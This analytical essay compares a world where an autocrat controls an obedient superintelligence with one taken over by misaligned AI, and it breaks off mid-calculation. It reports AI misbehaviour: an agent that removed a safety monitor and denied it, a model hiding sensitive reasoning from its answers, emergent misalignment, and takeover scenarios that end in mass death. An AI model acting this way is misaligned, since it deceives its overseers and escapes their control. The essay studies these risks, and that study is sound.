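# Autocrat-controlled aligned AI compared with misaligned AI: which future would be worse

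## The two futures and what is being compared

Writers on the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI) have described two broad ways a very powerful system could end badly for humanity. People might lose control of it, or a dictatorship might keep control of it. The question of which would be worse belongs to ethics and political philosophy, but it also matters in practice, because some of the people building advanced AI justify their haste by citing the fear that an authoritarian rival, usually the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), will build it first.

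Both futures begin with a superintelligence, an AI system or group of systems that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. It could design a new weapon, plan a military campaign and negotiate peace better than any general staff or foreign ministry. In the first future, an autocrat controls it. For example, engineers working for the CCP might build a superintelligence that obeys the party's leader. He tells it to identify every citizen who disapproves of his rule and to disable foreign armies, and it does. In the second, the same engineers build a system that looks obedient in testing but pursues a goal nobody gave it. It obeys no one, including the leader, and humanity either dies out or survives with no say in its own affairs.

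The two futures rest on much the same beliefs about technology. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts expert opinion into three camps. One expects the first actor with a superintelligence to dominate everyone else. Another expects humanity to lose control of the system and face extinction or permanent subjection. Both camps expect fast progress and overwhelming power, but they disagree about whether the operators can control the system. The third camp expects AI to replace much human labour without upsetting relations between states, and its members will think both futures far-fetched.

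### The terms

An AI is intent-aligned if it reliably tries to do what its controller wants, whether or not the controller wants good things. The controller, or principal, is the person, office or body whose wishes the builders meant the AI to serve. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei imagines an AI that reads the world's electronic communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government. If the principal asked for that list and the AI compiled it faithfully, the AI is intent-aligned. The word "aligned" is therefore not praise here, and it doesn't specify whether an authoritarian state would align its system to a leader, a party or a doctrine.

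A misaligned takeover is an outcome in which AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended gain lasting control over humanity, whether or not humans survive. Amadori and colleagues give the example of a superintelligence that covers the Earth's surface with data centres and power plants. It could do this without malice, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and computing power. The takeover could also happen without a sudden coup, if people gradually handed all their decisions over to AI systems.

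Autocracy is government that its subjects cannot remove by election or law. One person may run it, as Franco ran Spain, or a party may, as the CCP runs China. The definition covers both mild and murderous governments, including ones that do not yet exist. For example, Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that an AI system built by a private company might answer by default to the chief executive, who could then become a de facto dictator.

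Value lock-in occurs when one set of values governs the future for so long that later people cannot change it. For example, a ruler might order his superintelligence to protect the party's doctrine forever. If the system kept obeying after he died, later generations who rejected the doctrine could not repeal it. A misaligned AI that protected its own goals would lock them in just as firmly, so permanence alone does not determine which future is worse.

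A suffering risk is the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. The usual examples involve digital minds, which are software systems that may have experiences, including copies or simulations of people. A vengeful ruler might torment a million copies of one dissident. A misaligned AI might simulate billions of creatures that can feel, for some purpose of its own, without regard for how they felt. If such things are possible, some outcomes would be worse than extinction.

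### From a lead in AI to control of the world

An autocrat with an obedient superintelligence would not rule the world if his rivals had equally good ones. The autocratic future can therefore be global only if one actor's lead can grow into what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological and general superiority "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

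The argument for the premise starts with AI research. Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, whoever has the best systems improves fastest, so a lead of a few months could widen. Forethought says the leader might use this advantage to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, sabotage their AI projects and seize the resources of space. Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold, because a superior AI might find and strike nuclear submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches, and because a conquest by surveillance and propaganda might never offer a clear moment to threaten retaliation.

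Another route needs no violence. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an economy in which machines do all the labour, so that output buys more machine workers, which in turn produce more output. The essay models output at time t as Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate is then k times current output, so an economy twice the size of its rival grows twice as fast, and its share of their combined output approaches 100%. Trade weakens this result because the countries left behind can pool their economies. The leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them, and the United States, the largest economy, has about a quarter.

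Copying also makes it harder for a leader to outgrow the rest of the world, because rivals can take apart a robot or train their own models on the leader's without repeating the research. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could do so only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Firms in a market democracy would resist such an effort because they would lose export sales. A ruler whose obedient AIs ran both the government and the economy could stop the spread more easily, so this requirement is less of an obstacle in the autocratic case than in most others.

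The premise has serious critics. Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), predicts that a state could deploy a new AI capability in the field within weeks. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding replied in his ChinAI newsletter, in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), that general-purpose technologies have never spread that fast. Electricity took decades to change armies, and it did so more through communications, transport and logistics than through striking new weapons. But people had to learn to use all the technologies Ding cites, so they are a weaker guide to one that could redesign the factory and instruct the staff itself. Ding allows that self-improving AI might break the pattern.

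Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a race with a winner. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the United States got them first and its lead was enough to end a war, but its enemies had them soon afterwards. The Americans kept their monopoly for four years and did not use it to stop the Soviet programme. A leader may therefore also lose its lead by allowing rivals to catch up, so anyone who expects an autocrat to gain lasting control must expect him to be less restrained than the United States was.

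Tobias Sytsma of RAND, an American research organisation, has tried to work out when each side would be right. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), he simulated two competing economies under thousands of assumptions about how fast technology spreads and how strongly profits feed back into hardware. In some simulations the follower caught up, while in others a modest early lead compounded into extreme dominance, sometimes without self-improving AI. He calls lasting dominance "a robust structural possibility but not an inevitability". His model assumes that the systems work as instructed, so it applies only to the future in which alignment succeeds.

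Some who fear the CCP's use of AI do not expect one decisive moment. In its paper, Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest for advantage. Amodei adds that an autocracy could become very hard to overthrow even if it never conquered the world. Several powers, each with its own superintelligence and none able to beat the others, could each hold down their own people, much as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. That would be a lesser disaster than a single world autocracy, because each regime would still have something outside its control. A misaligned AI would also need a decisive advantage to take over, because it would not keep control of humanity for long if other systems could contain it. The cleanest comparison therefore assumes that the autocrat in one future and the misaligned AI in the other have each used such an advantage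 to take control.

### Value, likelihood and the identity of the winner

Disputes about AI and China tend to run three questions together: how good or bad each outcome would be, how likely each outcome is, and which state is likelier to keep its AI under control. A little notation keeps them apart. Suppose that state s builds the first superintelligence. Let pₛ be the chance that it loses control of the system, Aₛ the value of the future in which the system obeys that state, and M the value of a misaligned takeover. The expected value of that state's lead is then

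(1 − pₛ)Aₛ + pₛM.

Asking whether an autocrat's obedient superintelligence would be worse than a misaligned one means comparing Aₛ with M, and no discovery about pₛ can change the answer. Choosing a policy requires all the terms, and they can favour different choices. In an invented example, extinction is worth 0, a world under an autocracy 20 and a world under a democracy 100. If the autocracy had a 10 per cent chance of losing control and a reckless democracy 90 per cent, the expected value would be 18 if the autocracy led and 10 if the democracy did. If the democracy's risk fell to 50 per cent, the expected value of its lead would rise to 50, making it the better choice even though the ranking of the outcomes had not changed.

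The value of each future is worth studying separately from its likelihood, because estimates of likelihood are so far apart. Anyone who had to resolve that disagreement first would never reach the question of which outcome is worse. Amadori and colleagues reproduce a list of the odds well-known figures give of human extinction through loss of control. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts them at zero, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to study the danger, puts them above 95 per cent.

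The 2025 forum post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* shows how easily the questions can be confused. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people do; USG is the United States government.) The post asks what life would be like for a non-citizen under each country's system, which is a question about value. It then suggests that China's governing class is more intelligent than America's and that this might improve the odds of a good outcome. That could mean that China's leaders would use an obedient AI more wisely or that they would be more likely to get one at all, and each claim needs its own argument.

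The value of each future also depends on who ranks them. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats a misaligned takeover as no better for China than decisive American dominance, since China would lose its power either way. A government may well see it that way. But ordinary Chinese people might live comfortably under American dominance and die in a misaligned takeover, so they have grounds to rank the two differently.

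### Would fear of losing power make the CCP careful?

One argument about China shows why the separation matters. The CCP has spent decades making sure that no rival organisation can threaten it, and an uncontrolled superintelligence would be the most dangerous rival it had ever faced. The argument is that the party's worst trait, its intolerance of rivals, would therefore lead it to insist on ways of stopping its AI that American companies might neglect as they race one another.

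The best evidence for it comes from Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who studies the Chinese elite. In *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics* (2025), Shih told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about a Davos speech in which Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier responsible for technology, said that China should not go all out on AI before it knew where the brakes were. Shih thinks this reflects a fear that somebody, perhaps inside the party, will use AI to usurp the party's power. He expects the party to station people in agencies and companies with orders to stop a system if necessary, and he is "all but certain" that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, already has such a team. The host of the podcast Cognitive Revolution also came away with the impression of a cautious government after speaking to the head of a Beijing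 AI safety organisation in the episode *Chinese AI*.

Shih's account also contains reasons for doubt. When Patel asked what would make these people shut down an AI, Shih gave the example of material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, spreading faster than the censors could remove it. That kind of control guards against subversive content, but officials would have no reason to shut down an AI that concealed its aims. Shih also says that Xi Jinping badly wants to win the technological competition with the United States, and that nobody in the groups where Xi decides policy dares to argue with him. An official who discovered something wrong with the country's best AI system might prefer to keep quiet.

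Anthropic's paper adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants tighter limits on their access to chips. The compliance figures measure how easily people can misuse a model, not whether the model would escape its makers' control.

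The argument gives some reason to think that the CCP would want control, but much less reason to think that it would know how to get it. Even if the argument succeeded completely, it would lower our estimate of the chance that a Chinese superintelligence escapes without changing how good the future would be if the system obeyed. The party's desire for control may even make that future worse. According to Shih, the party will accept some deaths and a few years of slower growth to avoid losing power, and an obedient superintelligence would carry out that preference too.

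### Who asks, and why

The case for keeping democracies ahead depends on the autocratic future being very bad, because moving faster raises the risk of misaligned AI. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and Amodei calls it an existential imperative to keep the CCP from taking the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the more important AI turns out to be, the more it matters that the free world gets it first. But it also argues that safety work would have too small an effect on the competition to matter. If that is right, democracies have less need to risk one disaster to avoid the other.

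People who favor slowing down use the same comparison to argue the opposite. If rule by an autocrat is better than extinction, a country that rushes to avoid the autocrat may be accepting a larger chance of the worse outcome. Some of them also worry that merely expecting a decisive lead is dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that states convinced of an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage may enter an all-out race that endangers them all. This could happen even if the states are wrong about the advantage.

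Researchers who study suffering risks approach the comparison differently from most people, and many of them care little which country leads in AI. Most people treat extinction as the worst outcome and ask how much better a permanent autocracy would be. But if preventing extreme suffering matters most, extinction is no longer the worst outcome, and a ruler who keeps humanity alive and has unlimited power to punish may be more frightening.

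## What aligning a superintelligence to an authoritarian state would mean

Engineers told to align a superintelligence to "the state" would have to pick a more definite target, because a state is a collection of offices, laws, slogans and officials who disagree with one another, rather than a person whose wishes an AI could learn. They could make it obey whoever holds a certain office, carry out one leader's intentions, apply a doctrine, uphold the law, or pursue what the leader would want after learning more and reflecting. These five targets would mostly lead the AI to act the same way while the government is united, but to act differently when its members fight over who is in charge.

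China had such a fight in April 1976. Mao Zedong was dying, and a group of radicals close to him wanted to keep the vice premier, Deng Xiaoping, from power. Crowds came to Tiananmen Square to mourn Zhou Enlai, the late premier and Deng's ally, and many left poems attacking the radicals. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, declared the gathering counter-revolutionary, and police and militia cleared the square. Mao, who followed events largely through his nephew, approved, and Deng lost his posts. Mao died that September, and within a month his successor, Hua Guofeng, had arrested the radicals. Deng returned in 1977, and in 1978 the party declared that the protest had been revolutionary. Suppose the Politburo had owned a superintelligence and ordered it to clear the square and find the organisers.

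### Office, leader, doctrine and law

To align an AI to an office, engineers would train it to follow instructions that carry the right credentials and ignore everyone else, including people who used to hold the office. Successions and purges would cause little trouble, because Deng's access would end the day he was dismissed and his replacement's would begin. But the system would also obey a usurper who obtained the credentials, and whoever kept the register of officials could change who controlled it without retraining it. In April 1976 it would have cleared Tiananmen Square, because the Politburo gave the order. That October would have been harder, because the radicals Hua arrested were also Politburo members and he moved before the committee had voted. An AI that received orders from both sides would have settled the struggle by deciding which side represented the office.

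An AI aligned to Mao's own intentions would have treated the Politburo's order only as evidence of what Mao wanted. Engineers would have trained it on his speeches, private instructions and corrections until it could tell what he meant even when he put it badly. It could also have asked him directly, without going through his nephew. Its aims would have changed whenever he changed his mind, so a reversal of policy would have taken effect at once, and he could have purged anyone without risk of being purged himself. His death would have been a problem for this design. The engineers might have told the system to shut down at that point or to transfer its loyalty to a named heir, who would then have had a motive to hasten the succession. If they had told it to keep serving his last known wishes, the result would have been value lock-in.

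To align an AI to a doctrine that outlasts the leader, engineers would train it on the party's texts and on officials' rulings about how the texts apply. Power over the system would pass to whoever could edit the texts and order retraining. A succession wouldn't in principle change the doctrine, but parties reverse themselves. In February 1977 the party's newspapers, under Hua, promised to uphold whatever policy decisions Mao had made. An AI that followed that promise would have gone on treating the mourners as counter-revolutionaries, because Mao had approved that verdict, and it might have resisted Deng's return. If retraining is easy, the winning faction rewrites the doctrine and the AI in effect serves the office that does the editing. But an AI that cares enough about the doctrine to prevent its own retraining is no longer under the party's control.

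An AI trained to uphold the law could refuse the leader himself, but how much more protection this would offer depends on what the law says and who controls it. China's 1975 constitution, in force at the time, promised citizens freedom of assembly and demonstration but also made it their duty to support the party's leadership, so a law-abiding AI could have found grounds for either protecting the crowd or dispersing it. It would have needed an authoritative interpreter, and the courts answered to the party. The legislature did too, so a ruler who disliked a law could have had it changed. The law would still restrain him somewhat, because he would have to change it before he acted, and other people would see him do it. That restraint is also a reason to doubt that an autocrat would choose to align an AI to the law.

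### Idealised preferences

A leader could also ask his engineers for an AI that did what he would want if he knew more and had thought for longer. The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) put forward as the goal for a first superintelligence. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision without getting him the diamond. If he knew where the diamond was, he would choose box B. Yudkowsky calls this informed choice Fred's volition and thinks a very powerful machine should serve it.

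His proposal applies the idea to everyone alive. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. Knowing more removes errors of fact. Being closer to the people they wish they were removes desires they would rather not have. If Fred decides to kill Steve out of a hatred he hopes to outgrow, the murder is not part of Fred's volition. Growing up together means that the AI must also predict how people would influence one another, since nobody develops in isolation. The result is coherent where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly and few strongly oppose them.

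Yudkowsky names three ways such predictions can go wrong. A person's future choices may be unpredictable (spread), his wishes may contradict one another (muddle), or his wiser self may be so remote that his present self could not follow its reasons (distance). The AI should therefore require more agreement before it brings something about than before it prevents something. If the results are too chaotic, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely. The procedure is only a starting point, and humanity's extrapolated volition could replace it.

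An AI that served Mao's idealised preferences would first have corrected his factual mistakes. Mao's colleagues blamed Deng for organising the protest. If Mao had approved the crackdown because he believed them, and they were wrong, the AI might have refused the order on his behalf. That would require only a small extrapolation from his actual wishes, but nobody, including Mao, could check a prediction of what he would want after a thousand years of study. His objections would count only as evidence about his wiser self, so real power would lie with the people who wrote the extrapolation procedure. His death would matter little if the AI had a good enough model of him, and a purge or a change in the party line would matter only if it would have changed the wiser Mao's mind. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and approve or veto it. An autocrat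 would presumably want that job himself, but each veto would move the system back towards his present intentions.

Narrowing the procedure to one man also removes the equal vote that Yudkowsky thought made it fair. He holds that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and he wants to give people no reason to fight over who builds the machine. To show that the principle does not depend on liberal values, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are unusually afraid of making a mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. They would tell him not to trust his present self and to include the whole world in the extrapolation, since he would never agree to include only Islam. Because this advice is general, they ought to follow it too. The argument might persuade an autocrat who feared that he was wrong, but not one who simply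 wants to rule. Whether a single ruler's idealised preferences would be good is a separate dispute, which depends on how much reflection changes people.

### What Chinese regulators require now

Current Chinese practice comes closest to the doctrine target. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of the state. Article 17 calls for a security assessment. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, a technical document of March 2024 set out how to conduct it. A national standard that builds on that document, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025.

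The tests begin with the training data. Developers must blacklist any source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or inappropriate, a rule that Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* traces to a 2023 draft. The draft also listed 31 risks in five categories. Under the current standard, according to the vendor Tech Jack Solutions, assessors check 4,000 items of training data by hand and automatically scan a further 10 per cent sample, of which more than 98 per cent must pass.

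Assessors then test the finished model. They ask it 1,000 questions from a bank covering all 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. They also ask it 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 that it should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. Developers keep another bank of questions that the model should not refuse. In the 2024 document, these included questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, and the model could refuse no more than 5 per cent of them. A company therefore cannot pass by making its model refuse all political questions, because the model must avoid some subjects and give acceptable answers on others.

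Much of this concerns ordinary harms. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated an earlier draft of the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, lists pornography, bullying and defamation among the draft's targets, along with criticism of the party's monopoly on power. A companion draft on training data, which CSET translated as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, also classifies unflattering material about China as unsafe. CSET doubts that companies comply fully, writing in *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* that the rush to release new models makes it unclear how far developers will follow the rules.

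The standard would be a very weak method for aligning a superintelligence. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. The assessment would also not detect a system that gave approved answers while concealing another aim.

Independent audits confirm that the political part of the training has an effect. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu repeatedly put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. The developers' own choices probably account for much of the gap, because it remained when the researchers asked in English,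 a language in which uncensored text is plentiful. Training on text from a censored internet might also explain some of it. The models in the study are now several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to what current ones refuse.

### Can a model repeat a doctrine and still reason truthfully?

There is some evidence that a model can repeat an official line even when it has information that contradicts it. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, in their 2025 audit *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, gave DeepSeek's reasoning model 646 politically sensitive prompts and compared the reasoning it wrote before each answer with the answer itself. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but was left out of the answer or softened. The model tended to omit references to government accountability and to people organising collectively. At least in these cases, training had changed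 the model's answers more than the information it had learned.

An autocrat would want a system that told him the truth and told his subjects the official line. An AI that believed the masses always support the party could not have warned the Politburo that crowds were about to fill Tiananmen Square in April 1976. But a system trained to do both would have learned to hide what it knew from most people, and he would have to trust that it was not hiding things from him too. He could instead try to train the model to believe the doctrine, but a false belief is hard to isolate because facts support one another. A model that believed nobody had protested in the square would also need a false explanation of why Deng Xiaoping lost his posts that same week.

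Refusal alone is weaker evidence of dishonesty. An American model that refuses to explain how to make methamphetamine also withholds information it has, and few people would call that lying. It is worse for a model to describe an event in its reasoning and then claim to have no verified information about it.

Whether political training spreads to unrelated tasks is harder to establish. The most direct evidence comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which published tests of DeepSeek-R1 as a programming assistant in November 2025. On neutral requests, 19 per cent of the model's code contained a serious vulnerability. When the researchers added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27 per cent, although the location has no bearing on how to write secure software. They ran the downloadable model on their own machines, so a filter on DeepSeek's website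 cannot explain the result. When they asked for software for Falun Gong, the model refused 45 per cent of the time, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

CrowdStrike thought the model might have learned to associate certain words with something bad, and that its work suffered as a result. It did not suggest that anyone had trained the model to sabotage Tibetans. Betley, Tan and colleagues had shown earlier in 2025, in *Emergent Misalignment*, that narrow training can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without telling them. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, for instance by saying that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code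 for a security class. The model had apparently learned to act like an assistant that would deceive its users, even outside coding.

A doctrine would not necessarily have the same effect. A model might treat censorship as a form of deception, or as just another rule to follow. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model on party doctrine and another on an equal amount of neutral material, then compare their honesty and competence on non-political tasks. Without such a comparison, the Tibet result could reflect some other peculiarity of DeepSeek's training. If the effect is real, it would matter to the ruler as well as his subjects, because he would be relying on a system that training had changed in ways he had not asked for.

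### Limits on obedience

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, models should be obedient but refuse to do certain things. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October 2026 version makes faithfulness to human intent its foundation. OpenAI sets the boundaries, software developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the limits developers set. The previous version (OpenAI, 2025) ruled out using the models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) reports that the new version leaves these red lines unchanged. A model that kept to them would have refused to hunt for the organisers in Tiananmen Square, whichever faction had asked.

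A superintelligence aligned to an authoritarian state would not refuse the state's orders out of a mission of its own to improve the world. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If OpenAI trained them to obey only instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging moral questions on everyone's behalf.

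OpenAI also rejects the kind of machine that Yudkowsky recommended. In a passage of the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user will probably regret an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what he would decide as a decision he has already made. Yudkowsky considered a genie that behaves this way, explaining why a wish is dangerous and then granting it when Fred insists. He saw little moral difference between that and shooting Fred. They disagree partly because OpenAI is writing for models whose guesses about people may be wrong, while Yudkowsky imagined a machine that could predict Fred's regret better than Fred could.

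One weakness of the red lines as a guard against autocracy is that OpenAI can rewrite them, and so could a government that took over the company. That government could keep the whole command structure and replace the ban on persecution with a duty to protect the party. OpenAI also admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, a week after it disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

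### Whether "aligned" is the right word

Researchers use "alignment" in two ways. The narrower sense is intent alignment, which Paul Christiano did much to establish. An AI that faithfully hunted down mourners for the Politburo would be aligned with the Politburo in this sense. The broader sense includes values. Brian Christian's 2020 book *The Alignment Problem* describes the task as building systems that capture "our norms and values" as well as do what we want. By that standard, the same AI would be obedient but badly misaligned with the mourners, and arguably with humanity.

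The narrower usage separates the engineering question of whether a ruler could control his AI from the moral question of whether he should. But it fits some of the five targets better than others. An AI that serves an office or a living leader has an operator whose wishes it can follow or disobey. An AI that serves a doctrine or the law might disobey every official in the country and still do what its engineers trained it to do. An AI that serves a leader's idealised preferences would follow those over his actual ones, and he might call it misaligned the first time it overruled him.

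Solving the technical problem of alignment does not settle whom the AI will serve. A government with police and an army could wait for a laboratory to learn how to make a superintelligence pursue a chosen target, then take over the laboratory and choose the target itself. People may overlook this when a company announces progress on alignment, because many of them understand the word in a sense closer to the broader usage.

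## What a misaligned outcome could contain

A misaligned takeover could turn out very differently for people depending on the AI's goals. Suppose a company trains an AI to manage chip factories, and it escapes human control with the goal of building as many factories as it can. It might kill everyone and cover the planets with machinery that feels nothing. It might kill everyone but staff the factories with digital minds whose lives had some value of their own. It might keep a few million people alive in a reserve, with food and medicine but no influence outside it. If its training had also given it some concern for human welfare, it might rule people fairly kindly, but without their consent.

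The value of a misaligned takeover, M, is the average value of these futures, weighted by their likelihood. Two people may therefore disagree about whether such a takeover is worse than an autocrat's rule simply because one pictures extinction and the other a tolerable life under a strange ruler.

### Would anyone survive?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, regards extinction as the default outcome. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that training will not give a superintelligence the goals its developers intended. Evolution likewise gave humans substitutes for the goal of spreading their genes, such as a taste for sugar, which served that goal until people invented junk food. An AI with substitute goals would still need matter and energy, and people's air, water, food and bodies contain both. It would also have a reason to remove people, since they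 could build a second superintelligence with different goals. Even if it ignored people, the waste and heat from its self-copying machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within months. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively.

One hope is that an AI would find people worth trading with. The economic law of comparative advantage shows that a party who is better at everything can still gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that the law fails when the stronger party would gain more by overpowering the weaker one. People stopped using horses for work once they had cars, and they turned surplus horses into glue. MIRI says the survival of horses then depended on sentiment. But many horses are still alive because some people are fond of them, so the comparison does not rule out an AI that keeps some people alive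 because it is slightly fond of them.

Estimates differ on how likely that slight fondness is. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that a truly indifferent AI would destroy all sentient life from Earth. Ryan Greenblatt agrees in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, but he thinks complete indifference is unlikely. He estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, the expected death toll would be about half of the people then alive, with about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. The first figure is an average over futures in which nearly everyone dies and futures in which nearly everyone lives.

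Greenblatt's main reason is that sparing people would take very little of an AI's time or resources. It would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping people only as scanned copies of their brains might use a trillionth. The AI might have acquired enough concern for people in training to spare them, or others might offer it something in return for doing so. These could be aliens it meets later or, more speculatively, distant agents with whom it could co-operate without any contact, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. Greenblatt thinks it about 85 per cent likely that an AI would have at least a small motive of this kind, and about 20 per cent likely that a small motive would not be enough, because the AI might be in a hurry, be racing other AIs, or never act on so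 minor a goal.

He puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15 per cent. The possibility that an AI would want to kill people or remake them adds about 4 points, and killings during the takeover itself, for example by a pandemic, add about 5. In the futures without extinction he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which brings total expected deaths to about half of all people.

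Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a speculative subject, and his result depends heavily on the 85 per cent figure. A reader who replied to him put the chance that an AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The reader argued that if developers had managed to make an AI care about people, there would probably have been no takeover, and that a distorted form of concern would more likely produce simulated humans who praised the AI all day. Survival could also be grim, since Greenblatt would count people as survivors even if an AI boiled the oceans and kept them in a shelter.

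The comparison with autocracy may depend less on human survival than this dispute suggests, and more on the AI's values. In an invented example, extinction is worth 0, survival without power 10 and a world under an autocracy 20. If 25 per cent of misaligned takeovers end in extinction and the rest in powerless survival, a takeover is worth 7.5 on average. If 90 per cent end in extinction, it is worth 1. The autocracy is better in both cases. But if 30 per cent of takeovers put an AI with partly human values in charge, and its rule is worth 60, the result changes. With 25 per cent extinction and 45 per cent powerless survival, a takeover is then worth 22.5, which makes the autocracy the worse outcome.

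### When AI successors might have value

If an AI replaced humanity, its own life or the lives of the minds it created might still have value. In 2018 Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs would make good successors. He counted an AI as a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. He guessed, with very little confidence, that what such AIs did with the universe might recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to align them. He thought further work could move that estimate to zero or to more than 90 per cent.

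Christiano distinguished an AI's capacity to suffer or flourish from the worth of its goals. The first bears on how people ought to treat it, but its goals matter more for the long run because they would determine what it did with the other stars and galaxies. He warned against assuming that AIs would be like humanity's children and make strange art of their own, when they might equally resemble an automated PepsiCo, spreading through space and maximising something like profit. Such an AI might be very good at seeming to deserve sympathy, because a company could train it to do so.

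In Christiano's most hopeful example, people simulate a planet until intelligent life evolves there, then give its inhabitants control of the real world. Nobody would have trained these beings to obey, but their history would be much like ours, so it is hard to see why they would deserve the future less than we do. People could also check beforehand whether the beings would be as generous to someone else. Christiano did not think the plan was practical.

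This example assumes alignment in the broad sense, because people would trust such a civilisation only if they expected its values to resemble their own. It does not assume intent alignment, because a being can share our values without taking orders from us.

Some later writers argue that people who controlled obedient AIs would mostly use them to raise their own consumption, not to fill the universe with good lives. Unaligned AIs might be conscious, perhaps more so than humans, and might care more than most humans do about the general welfare. But nobody knows which machines would be conscious, and an indifferent AI might equally create minds that suffered.

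Christiano still preferred an aligned AI, because it would give humanity more time to think before doing anything irreversible. Under an autocrat, only the autocrat would be sure of having that option, so a successor could more easily be the better outcome. If an aligned AI under a democracy is worth 100 and extinction 0, Christiano's gamble is worth 90. If the AI obeys an autocrat whose world is worth 20, the same gamble is worth 18. A successor worth 30 would then be worse than the democratic gamble but better than the autocratic one.

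### Why a human takeover might be worse

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

Davidson expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average human does, because humans and AIs acquire their characters differently. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life still rewards people who behave badly without getting caught. AI developers reward their systems for being helpful, honest and harmless, and can monitor an AI's conduct, and even its reasoning, far more closely than a society can monitor its members.

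But the comparison should include only the AIs and humans that would seize power. The average AI or human would not, and those that would are probably worse than average. Davidson pictures humans and AIs as two curves on a scale from evil to saintly. The curve for humans is narrow, because we know roughly what people want, such as love, friendship, pleasure and games. The curve for AIs sits further towards the saintly end but is much wider, because nobody knows what future AIs will value. He draws a line near the evil end and supposes that only those below it seize power. The AI curve has a longer tail below the line, so the typical AI that seizes power may be worse than the typical human who does.

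Some invented numbers show how the order can reverse. Suppose that moral quality follows a bell curve in each group, that humans average 0 and AIs 1, and that the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1 for humans and 3 for AIs. If only those below −2 seize power, the average quality of those who do is

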